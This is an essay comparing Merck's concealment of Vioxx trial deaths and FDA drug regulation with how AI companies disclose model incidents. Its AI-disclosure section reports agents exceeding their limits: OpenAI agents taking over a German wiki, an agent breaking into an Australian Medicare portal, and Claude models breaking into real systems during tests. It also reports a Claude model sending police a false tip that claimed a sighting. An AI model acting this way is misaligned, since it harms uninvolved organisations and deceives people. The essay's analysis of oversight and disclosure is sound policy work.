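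The most serious evidence concerns deaths in Merck's trials of whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, which it did not. In April 2001 a company statistician combined two of these trials and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients taking rofecoxib, against 12 among 1,078 taking a placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, the death rate was about three times as high among patients assigned to the drug. Merck did not send this analysis to the FDA. In July it sent one with 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, and told the agency that the deaths showed no specific increase in risk.

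Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, traced most of the discrepancy to how Merck counted deaths. The April analysis compared everyone assigned to rofecoxib with everyone assigned to placebo, whether or not they kept taking their tablets. The July figures apparently left out most people who died more than 14 days after their last dose. If a woman stopped taking a drug because it made her legs swell and died of a heart attack a month later, a count of deaths "on treatment" would omit her, even if the drug had caused the heart attack.

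Counting only deaths on treatment can be legitimate. Psaty and Kronmal accept that it can be the more sensitive method when a drug is harmful only while people take it. But Merck already had the more alarming result and gave the regulator the milder one. A company that tests its own AI models can likewise choose which runs to count, and outsiders who see only the final figure cannot tell what another count would have shown.

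Even the milder figures worried the FDA. In December 2001 the agency asked whether the safety board and ethics committees overseeing the larger trial knew about the deaths, and whether they thought it ethical to continue. Merck replied that the trial had no safety board, that the company had not told the ethics committees, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". The trial continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people died in the rofecoxib group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck's researchers and their colleagues published the two trials in 2004 and 2005, and wrote that patients generally tolerated the drug well.

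Merck said the charges were "false, misleading" or lacked context (American Medical News, 2008). KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants* reports that a lawyer for the company told reporters it had rebutted the charges in court, and that he and a spokesman said it had later given the FDA the revised figures. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the agency received the fuller data, but say this happened only in 2003 and without detailed analysis. Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, which is a reason to check his interpretation, but this does not affect the April figures, which Merck's own statistician produced.

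It is less clear whether clotting caused the extra deaths. Kronmal counted 21 deaths from heart disease on rofecoxib and 6 on placebo, but Jenkins and Seligman found no significant difference in heart attacks, strokes and similar events in the same trials. Merck still had a particular reason to be open about these deaths, because it was citing early results from the Alzheimer's trials as evidence that rofecoxib did not cause clots and that naproxen must therefore explain the VIGOR results.

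In a companion article in the same issue of *JAMA*, Joseph Ross and three colleagues accused Merck of hiring outside writers to draft papers and then naming prestigious academics as lead authors, some of whom had done little of the work. The Rheumatologist notes that plaintiffs' lawyers had paid Ross and his colleagues as consultants. Merck's lawyer answered that the academics had helped to draft and review the papers. But Jeffrey Lisse, first author of a report that left out some of the deaths in a 12-week Vioxx trial, described a smaller role. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, he said that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that the company wrote the first draft. Ghostwriting gives readers the impression that someone independent has checked a result, though it does not make the result false.

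### What the lawsuits settled

By the end of 2005 Merck faced about 9,200 lawsuits in the United States, according to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, and the number later grew to roughly 27,000. Merck fought the cases one by one and won most of those that reached a jury. In November 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the rest, without admitting fault. To qualify, patients had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke and had been taking Vioxx shortly beforehand, but they did not have to prove that the drug had caused it or that Merck had deceived anyone. The size of the payment is therefore better evidence of how much Merck valued ending the litigation than of who was right.

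The criminal case against Merck covered only illegal marketing. In November 2011 the US Department of Justice announced that the company would plead guilty to a misdemeanour and pay a fine of about $322 million for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA approved that use in 2002. Merck also paid $628 million to settle civil claims, including an allegation that its representatives had misled doctors about the drug's safety for the heart, but it did not admit those claims. The memos, the deleted data and the two sets of death figures are better evidence of concealment than either settlement.

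### The experts who would have let it return

In February 2005, five months after Merck withdrew Vioxx (rofecoxib), the FDA asked 32 outside advisers about the three COX-2 inhibitors it had approved. They all agreed that the drugs increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. They still voted 31 to 1 to keep celecoxib on the market, 17 to 13, with two abstentions, to keep valdecoxib (Bextra), and 17 to 15 to allow the sale of Vioxx.

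The rheumatologist Susan Manzi, who voted for rofecoxib, noted that it was the only COX-2 inhibitor approved for children with rheumatoid arthritis, the only one shown to reduce stomach events compared with other NSAIDs, and a drug that people with sulfa allergies could take, Managed Healthcare Executive reported. Other members attached conditions. The cardiologist Steven Nissen would have been comfortable only with the 12.5 mg dose, a quarter of the dose in VIGOR. Some wanted doctors to try other NSAIDs first.

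The panel also heard from David Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied the records of California Medicaid patients. He said the heart risk from rofecoxib appeared within the first 30 days. Trials had missed this, he said, because they were too small and their volunteers too healthy. The chairman, Alastair Wood, explained why the case was so hard for regulators. When a drug causes a rare illness such as acute liver failure, doctors may suspect the drug after a few cases. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who sees one in an elderly patient has no particular reason to blame the painkiller, and thousands of extra cases can go unnoticed.

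The vote soon came under attack. The *New York Times* reported that ten of the 32 advisers had recently consulted for makers of the drugs. By its count, the others had opposed Vioxx's return by 14 votes to 8. Prescrire International (2005), an independent drug bulletin, called the committees biased and accused regulators of favouring companies over patients. The criticism is serious, although some of the ten may have worked only for Pfizer, which sold the two competing drugs and had no obvious interest in bringing Vioxx back. Even among the other 22 advisers, more than a third would have allowed the drug. Wood complained to Lenzer (2005), in *FDA advisers warn*, that the press had made too much of the panel's decision not to recommend withdrawal and too little of its finding that the drugs were dangerous.

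In April 2005 Jenkins and Seligman set out the FDA's conclusions. All three drugs raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo, but the data were not sufficient to rank them by risk. Large trials had not shown a clear difference in risk between them and older painkillers such as ibuprofen and diclofenac. The two officials therefore recommended treating the danger as a "class effect" of all NSAIDs except aspirin, with a prominent warning on every prescription product. They worried that patients would otherwise switch to an older drug and wrongly assume it was safe.

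Their recommendations for each drug took account of its benefits as well as its harms. They wanted Bextra off the market because it could cause fatal skin reactions and had no demonstrated advantage. They would keep Celebrex, although one trial had found two to three times as many heart attacks, strokes and related deaths on it as on a placebo. They therefore did not treat a doubled risk of clotting as enough by itself to withdraw a painkiller. They acknowledged that Vioxx was the only one of the three proven to reduce serious stomach bleeding, and asked that the FDA's safety board and another advisory committee examine any proposal to bring it back. Merck never sold it again.

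The FDA singled out the 50 mg dose of rofecoxib (Vioxx). In studies of ordinary patients, risk rose most consistently at that dose, to two to three times the usual level. At 25 mg the increase was smaller and did not always appear.

### What researchers learned later

A 2013 analysis in *The Lancet* pooled the results of more than 600 trials of NSAIDs. It found that COX-2 inhibitors raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths by a little over a third. High doses of diclofenac, an older, widely used painkiller, raised it by about as much. For every 1,000 patients at moderate risk who took one of these drugs for a year, about three more had such an event, and one of the three died. High-dose naproxen did not appear to raise the risk. So Merck was partly right that naproxen was different, but the drug seemed harmless to the heart rather than strongly protective. Naproxen also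 roughly quadrupled the rate of serious stomach complications, while COX-2 inhibitors less than doubled it.

Nissen later led PRECISION, a trial published in 2016 that compared celecoxib (Celebrex) with ibuprofen and naproxen in about 24,000 arthritis patients at raised risk of heart disease. Heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths were no more common on moderate doses of celecoxib than on the older drugs, and stomach problems were less common. More than two-thirds of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end, which tends to make treatments look alike. The trial supports the decision to keep Celebrex on the market, but it can't show that Vioxx (rofecoxib) was safe because it didn't test that drug.

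Estimates of the total harm from Vioxx vary widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts it at about 100,000 heart attacks in the United States and 10,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives a figure of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, 40,000 to 60,000 of them fatal, which it attributes to a 2005 paper by Graham and colleagues.

The trials offer a rough check on these figures. In APPROVe, rofecoxib caused about 4 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients a year. At that rate, 100,000 extra heart attacks would require some 24 million patient-years. Roughly 20 million Americans took Vioxx during its five years on the market, many of them briefly, so the estimate looks high unless ordinary users were at much higher risk than the trial's volunteers. They may well have been, since APPROVe excluded people with recent heart attacks or strokes. The number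 of deaths is more doubtful. Neither VIGOR nor APPROVe recorded a clear excess of deaths from heart disease, and *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* notes that the extra heart attacks in VIGOR were all non-fatal. The deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, however, suggest that the drug did increase mortality. Tens of thousands of extra heart attacks seem likely, but there is no reliable count of the deaths.

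### The attempt to bring it back

People with haemophilia, whose blood clots poorly, often bleed into their joints and develop severe arthritis. Ordinary NSAIDs are risky for these patients because the drugs make bleeding worse, and many patients rely on opioids. In November 2017 the FDA gave rofecoxib orphan status for treating this arthritis. Orphan status offers companies incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases.

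In *Could Vioxx Make a Comeback?*, Shultz and Curfman argued for a trial of the drug. They cited evidence that people with haemophilia die of heart disease less often than others, and that long-term opioid use also raises the risk of heart attacks. They proposed giving Vioxx only to patients with healthy hearts, under restricted distribution like that already used for thalidomide in the United States. Critics feared that doctors would soon prescribe it to other people. Curfman had signed the *New England Journal*'s expression of concern as an editor there. He still thought that Merck had misrepresented its results, but he also thought some patients might be better off with the drug.

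A small company, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, began the trial. It planned to compare rofecoxib with a placebo for 12 weeks and then follow patients on the drug for another year, excluding anyone with a history of major heart disease or stroke. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Rofecoxib Efficacy and Safety Evaluation Trial in Hemophilic Arthropathy (RESET-HA)* lists 46 locations and two enrolled patients. The trial ended with too few patients to show whether Curfman was right.

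### Who could have taken it with an honest label?

Even if Merck had fully disclosed its risks, Vioxx would have been a bad choice for almost everyone at 50 mg a day over the long term. Per 1,000 patients a year, the group taking Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the VIGOR trial had 8 fewer dangerous stomach events than the naproxen group and 10 more serious clotting events. That is a poor trade, especially since a patient worried about ulcers could have taken naproxen with a drug that reduces stomach acid. Lower doses would also have been a bad choice for people who already had heart disease, because even a modest relative increase in their risk would have added many heart attacks.

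The case against Vioxx is much weaker for a younger patient with a healthy heart, severe arthritis and a history of bleeding ulcers, if she had tried the alternatives and would take 12.5 or 25 mg. She might reasonably have accepted the risk, and the FDA's advisers split almost evenly over whether patients like her should have that choice. Her doctor would still have had incomplete evidence, because VIGOR measured the stomach benefit only at 50 mg.

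The judgment against Merck for concealment holds for all of these patients, and the concealment made the drug more dangerous in practice. Only 4% of the patients in the VIGOR trial had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for protective aspirin, yet they suffered 8 of its 24 heart attacks, all 8 while on Vioxx. Doctors who read those figures as a warning about Vioxx could have avoided prescribing it to such patients in 2000. The American label carried no caution for people with heart disease until 2002.

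## Do AI companies disclose dangers as drug makers must?

In 2007, three years after Merck withdrew Vioxx, Congress made it much harder for drug companies to withhold bad trial results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act requires whoever runs a drug trial, other than the first small safety tests, to register it on a public website within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Results are normally due a year after researchers finish measuring the main outcome. They must include the serious harms in each treatment group and, since 2017, deaths from any cause. Under these rules, Merck would have had to publicly report the deaths in its Alzheimer's trials.

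During a trial, a company has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected harm that its drug may have caused, or 7 days if the harm was fatal or life-threatening. Once the drug is on sale, the company has 15 days to report any serious harm that the label doesn't mention, whether or not it thinks the drug was the cause. Milder harms go into periodic reports. The label must describe the known risks, and since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a new warning, which it previously had to negotiate.

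Trial sponsors often break these rules. In 2020 the Oxford researchers DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked about 4,200 trials whose results were due, and found that the sponsors, who included universities as well as companies, had posted results on time for only 41%. They could count the missing results only because the trials were registered. Nobody has to register a test of an AI model before running it, so outsiders can't tell when a company hasn't reported one.

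### What the law requires of AI companies

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's version, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

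In the European Union, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading companies have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for these reports. Much of this information goes only to officials. The United States has no federal equivalent, though a House bill of June 2026 would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

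California gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical incident, the same deadline as the drug rule, but it defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer can also count if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a website and hurt nobody, the incident would usually fall outside the law. Drug makers must report milder side effects periodically, but AI developers have no periodic report that would cover such an incident.

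The public therefore depends heavily on what companies choose to publish. Companies describe their tests of a new model in long documents called system cards, and California now requires part of what these contain. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months under its own safety policy, and separate accounts of misbehaviour by its models, such as *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

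### How quickly the incidents of 2026 came out

Most of the incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

At first OpenAI did not disclose one of the strangest incidents. From mid-May its agents took over DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explained its silence by saying the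 episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". This is a poor reason, because repeated cases are what turn a suspicion into a safety signal. A drug maker can't leave out a second case of liver failure because it resembles the first. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

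Anthropic was also slow, but because it had overlooked an incident. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did, but had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff came across the overlooked transcripts in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

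On 9 October Anthropic described less severe cases. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a homicide tip to a police website and claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The Philadelphia police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged the cases to have had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and withheld the agencies' names, partly at their request.

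| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into an outside system during a test | January | August | 9 September, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | Early September, by Reuters and outside researchers |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June | By September | September |
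| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Within about two months | 9 October, by Anthropic |

Stricter deadlines would have done little to shorten some of these delays, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident puts no pressure on the company to look for incidents. Drug makers work under the same kind of deadline, but doctors can see their patients' injuries, and doctors traced the birth defects to thalidomide. An organisation may never notice that a model has entered its systems, while the company that ran the model holds the transcripts. Outsiders sometimes find the evidence, as in the wiki case, but those agents had left thousands of public posts.

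Some in Congress have asked for more disclosure. In a letter to Amodei, Congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he had requested or told him how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits. That number would be useful because a list of selected incidents doesn't show how common such incidents are.

Such lists can also mislead readers about which company has the worse models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post, but Anthropic may have more cases only because it publishes more. A company that reports freely looks worse than a rival that reports less, which is a good argument for making every company report to the same standard.

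### What outside reviewers saw

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of whether Anthropic's models might do catastrophic harm on their own. METR reviewed the company's internal version of the report. Its best guess was that the risk in July had been low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

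The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. The difference between the versions resembles that between Merck's two sets of death figures, except that Anthropic gave the worse evidence to outsiders and let them describe how it affected their assessment, although it had the right to veto their review.

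Anthropic withheld more in early November, when it allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up the company's own research but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to a statement quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason has some merit, because details of how to speed up AI research might help someone build a more dangerous model, whereas a table of side effects can't help anyone make a more dangerous drug. Those details are also worth money to competitors, and in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) Anthropic gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything.

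The FDA deals with trade secrets by demanding the full data and keeping parts of it confidential. METR can't demand data from AI companies. Anthropic now gives one METR team access similar to an employee's, but it does so by agreement and could end the arrangement.

Even full access would not produce results comparable to a drug trial's. For its February risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate AI research. Most of the tests had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about safety that others could verify or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.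 A law that only ordered companies to publish their results would let them decide what counts as a result. A law could at least require them to announce beforehand which tests they will run and what outcome would stop a release.

AI companies volunteer some embarrassing facts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary (2026) on the company's report of the same name, points to Anthropic's admission that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

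### Does an open warning excuse the danger?

The FDA requires drug makers to say what harm a drug can cause, how often it occurs and who is most at risk. A label that reads "this pill may be dangerous" isn't enough. Likewise, AI leaders' general warnings about catastrophe don't excuse them from reporting particular incidents. OpenAI's silence about the wiki supports the conclusion that it concealed a harm, though a minor one. The leaders have not hidden the larger danger, but even if they also published every incident promptly, it would remain an open question whether they may go on exposing people to that danger.

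A drug warning lets patients refuse a risk as well as learn about it. A woman who reads that a migraine pill raises her risk of a stroke can decide not to take it. If she takes it anyway, she has accepted the risk, which is largely why a clear warning helps protect the maker in court. Someone who reads Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" can stop using Claude, but she will still face almost exactly the same danger. Whether it can ever be right to impose such a risk without consent is a further moral question.

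Vaccines are a closer comparison, because they can put people at risk who never took them. The live virus in oral polio vaccine can spread from a vaccinated child to other people and, very rarely, paralyse one of them. Those people received no warning label and had no chance to refuse. Their governments accepted the risk for them and could stop using the vaccine, as the United States did in 2000. AI leaders' warnings do the most good when they reach people who have similar power to stop the risk. A company that tells legislators the truth gives them a chance to stop it, which the tobacco companies never did. Until legislators act, though, the company still decides for everyone whether to take the risk.

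On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that meanwhile "there will be great companies created". It also quotes Amodei and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, and comments: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

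This is a complaint about the balance of risk and benefit, and more candour would not answer it. The leaders' openness helps the plaintiffs because it shows that the companies knew of the danger, though it is weaker evidence of how large the danger is. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and point to past incidents as well as future ones. California generally lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No court had ruled when they filed.

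If the suit succeeds, executives elsewhere may stop voicing their fears publicly. Drug law avoids this problem by requiring warnings, so a company can't protect itself by staying silent.

Florida's case against OpenAI, filed in June, is closer to the older cases about concealment. The state accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is and has asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight.

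The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating. According to CBS News, it confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the agency has found wrongdoing.

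The commission can act against practices that are "deceptive", meaning they mislead customers, or "unfair". A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. By that standard, a warning is a defence only if it enables people to avoid the harm. But the test protects consumers, so it is hard to apply when the person at risk has never used the product.

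Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies sued in November had not yet filed a response the day after the suit, but their general position is clear from other statements. After Florida asked for limits on its work, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that safety rules should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". Several chief executives have said they favour slowing down. A company that stopped alone might not make the public any safer, because its rivals could carry on, but companies that agreed to stop together could face a different lawsuit. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case, filed in September, that accuses four companies of coordinating a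 slowdown at their subscribers' expense.

This is a serious defence of continuing to build while others do, but it doesn't justify any particular speed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as a year ago, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. He may sincerely want a rule that also binds his rivals, but in the meantime his warnings have not given the people at risk any way to refuse that risk.

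## Does requiring proof before sale save more lives than it costs?

A warning label leaves the decision about a drug to patients and their doctors. American law also lets the FDA decide beforehand whether a company may sell the drug. Congress gave the agency that power in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze, killed 107 people. In October 1962 Congress voted unanimously to strengthen that power through the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Economists have argued ever since about whether the amendments have helped or hurt patients.

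### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began his hearings in 1959 because he was worried about drug prices. Witnesses told him that companies charged too much for new drugs that worked no better than old ones, and that doctors had little information about drugs except advertising. His bill might well have failed if newspapers had not reported in 1962 how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market.

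The amendments required a company to provide "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that its drug worked. These are usually trials that compare patients on the drug with similar patients who don't receive it. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) quotes the FDA's Robert Temple, who called this "a revolutionary requirement". Applications no longer took effect automatically, so a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to send the FDA their plans before testing a drug on people, and researchers had to obtain patients' informed consent, with some exceptions.

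Congress applied the new standard to old drugs too. Outside experts reviewed the medicines that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 (Neal Museum, 2024). The FDA says thousands of prescription products have left the American market since the law passed.

The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kelsey had blocked it under the older safety rule. The controls on testing were a better response to the scandal, because Merrell had given the drug to patients and called it research. Still, safety and effectiveness are hard to judge separately. A drug that kills 1 patient in 1,000 may be worth taking if it cures a cancer, but not if it does nothing. *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation* notes that FDA reviewers already considered effectiveness when they judged safety under the 1938 law.

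### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can approve a bad drug, or it can refuse or delay a good one. Statisticians call approving a useless drug a Type I error and rejecting an effective one a Type II error. For a trial of a given size, demanding stronger results makes Type I errors rarer and Type II errors more common. A larger trial reduces both, but patients wait longer for the answer.

Suppose a new heart drug would save 5,000 lives a year, and the FDA takes two years longer than it needs to approve it. Ten thousand people die because of the delay, but doctors record their deaths as heart attacks, and their families never learn that a drug under review might have saved them. If the agency instead approves a drug that destroys the livers of 50 people, their doctors report the cases and Congress holds hearings. A 2015 commentary published by FEE, a free-market foundation, says that the victims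 of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard".

### Peltzman's estimate

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the losses caused by the amendments. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a never-before-sold active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate the law's effect, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62, in which the number of new drugs depended on prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the amendments.

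The harm from losing those drugs depends on their value, which Peltzman estimated from what buyers were willing to pay. He calculated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a consumer surplus (the most they would pay minus what they actually pay) of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. A permanent loss of $42 million a year, discounted at 10% a year, has a present value of $42 million / 0.10, or $420 million.

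Peltzman then subtracted the money the law had saved people from wasting on useless drugs. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they should have dropped the worst drugs as they gained experience. But drugs introduced in 1960–62 held an average of 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He concluded that the waste had been trivial, and that the law cost consumers $330–400 million for each year's drugs, about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

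This argument assumes that doctors can tell from experience whether a drug works, but they often can't. In the 1980s many American doctors gave encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. The doctors' belief in the treatment kept sales steady, but when researchers ran a controlled trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

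Peltzman also checked his result against expert judgments, some of which favour the law more than he acknowledged. The American Medical Association's reviewers had assessed 80 of the new drugs from 1960–62 and 94 from 1964–70. By Peltzman's deliberately broad count, 20% of the earlier group were of doubtful effectiveness or poor value, compared with about 10% of the later group. He gave more weight to the money wasted, which had fallen only about as fast as the total value of new drugs. His paper excluded drug safety, so it can't show whether the law saved lives.

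### Did the law cause the decline?

The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman used an equation to attribute this earlier fall to market conditions and predict a recovery. The equation was based on only 15 years of data, so the prediction deserves some doubt.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for everything his equation could not explain. Chemists might have made the easy discoveries already, in the 1950s. Better toxicity tests had made research more expensive, and thalidomide had frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing", fewer adventurous drugs would have entered testing.

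FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that the decline in new drugs was limited to unimportant ones. Grabowski and his co-authors found little support for this. Most academic lists also showed a decline in important new drugs, and drugs introduced in the previous five years fell from 20% of sales in 1961 to 5.5% in 1971.

To separate the law's effect from other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, where companies had the same science and the same memory of thalidomide. A British committee reviewed drugs for safety before sale from 1963, but Britain did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and almost threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened in the United States without the law, the law roughly doubled the cost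 of developing a new drug. Their full analysis estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for a little over a third of the total rise.

That is strong evidence that the law mattered and that Peltzman was wrong to blame it alone. The comparison could understate or overstate the law's effect. British companies also sold to Americans, so the law probably reduced their output too, which would make its true effect larger than the comparison shows. But the researchers had only two years of British figures from before the law.

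Americans also waited longer for the drugs that did appear. The United States introduced slightly more new drugs than Britain in the early 1960s, but about half as many by 1966–71. Critics called this the "drug lag". According to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, the time needed to develop a drug had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade by the mid-1970s.

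### Reputation, AIDS and faster review

The FDA's concern for its reputation may help explain why it accepts so much delay. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010), a history of the agency, argues that its reputation is the main source of its power and also limits what it can do. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe the agency "has kept them safe". One disastrous approval can damage that belief, while officials who refuse a drug can usually approve it later. *Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that regulators win esteem by blocking products that might do harm.

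The same reputation can help drug companies, because doctors who trust the FDA's review will prescribe a pill from a firm they have never heard of. A former FDA employee, reviewing Carpenter's book in Asterisk, credits the agency with creating "the very system that makes drug development possible". Peltzman had looked for such a benefit in the demand for new drugs, but found that demand had fallen.

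The AIDS epidemic drew public attention to people harmed by delays in drug approval. In October 1988, about a thousand protesters from the activist group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in March 1987, after a trial in which 19 of 137 patients on a placebo died, compared with 1 of 145 on AZT. When a drug's effect is that large, a controlled trial can provide proof within months.

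From 1987 the FDA let some patients with life-threatening illnesses take promising drugs while trials continued. In 1992 it formalised "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug based on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, but requires it to confirm later that patients benefit. The same year Congress made companies pay fees for reviews. Meadows reports that the money allowed the FDA to increase its reviewing staff by 60%, and that its goal for 2002 was to finish reviews within ten months. Reviews had been slow partly because the FDA had too few reviewers, which the government could fix without lowering the standard of proof.

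Faster approval also had drawbacks. In 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it slowed the growth of tumours. Later trials did not show that patients lived longer, and the agency revoked the approval in 2011. The Treatment Action Group, an AIDS activist group, had foreseen this problem in 1994, when it asked the FDA not to rush the approval of the HIV drug saquinavir because patients might then never find out how well it worked.

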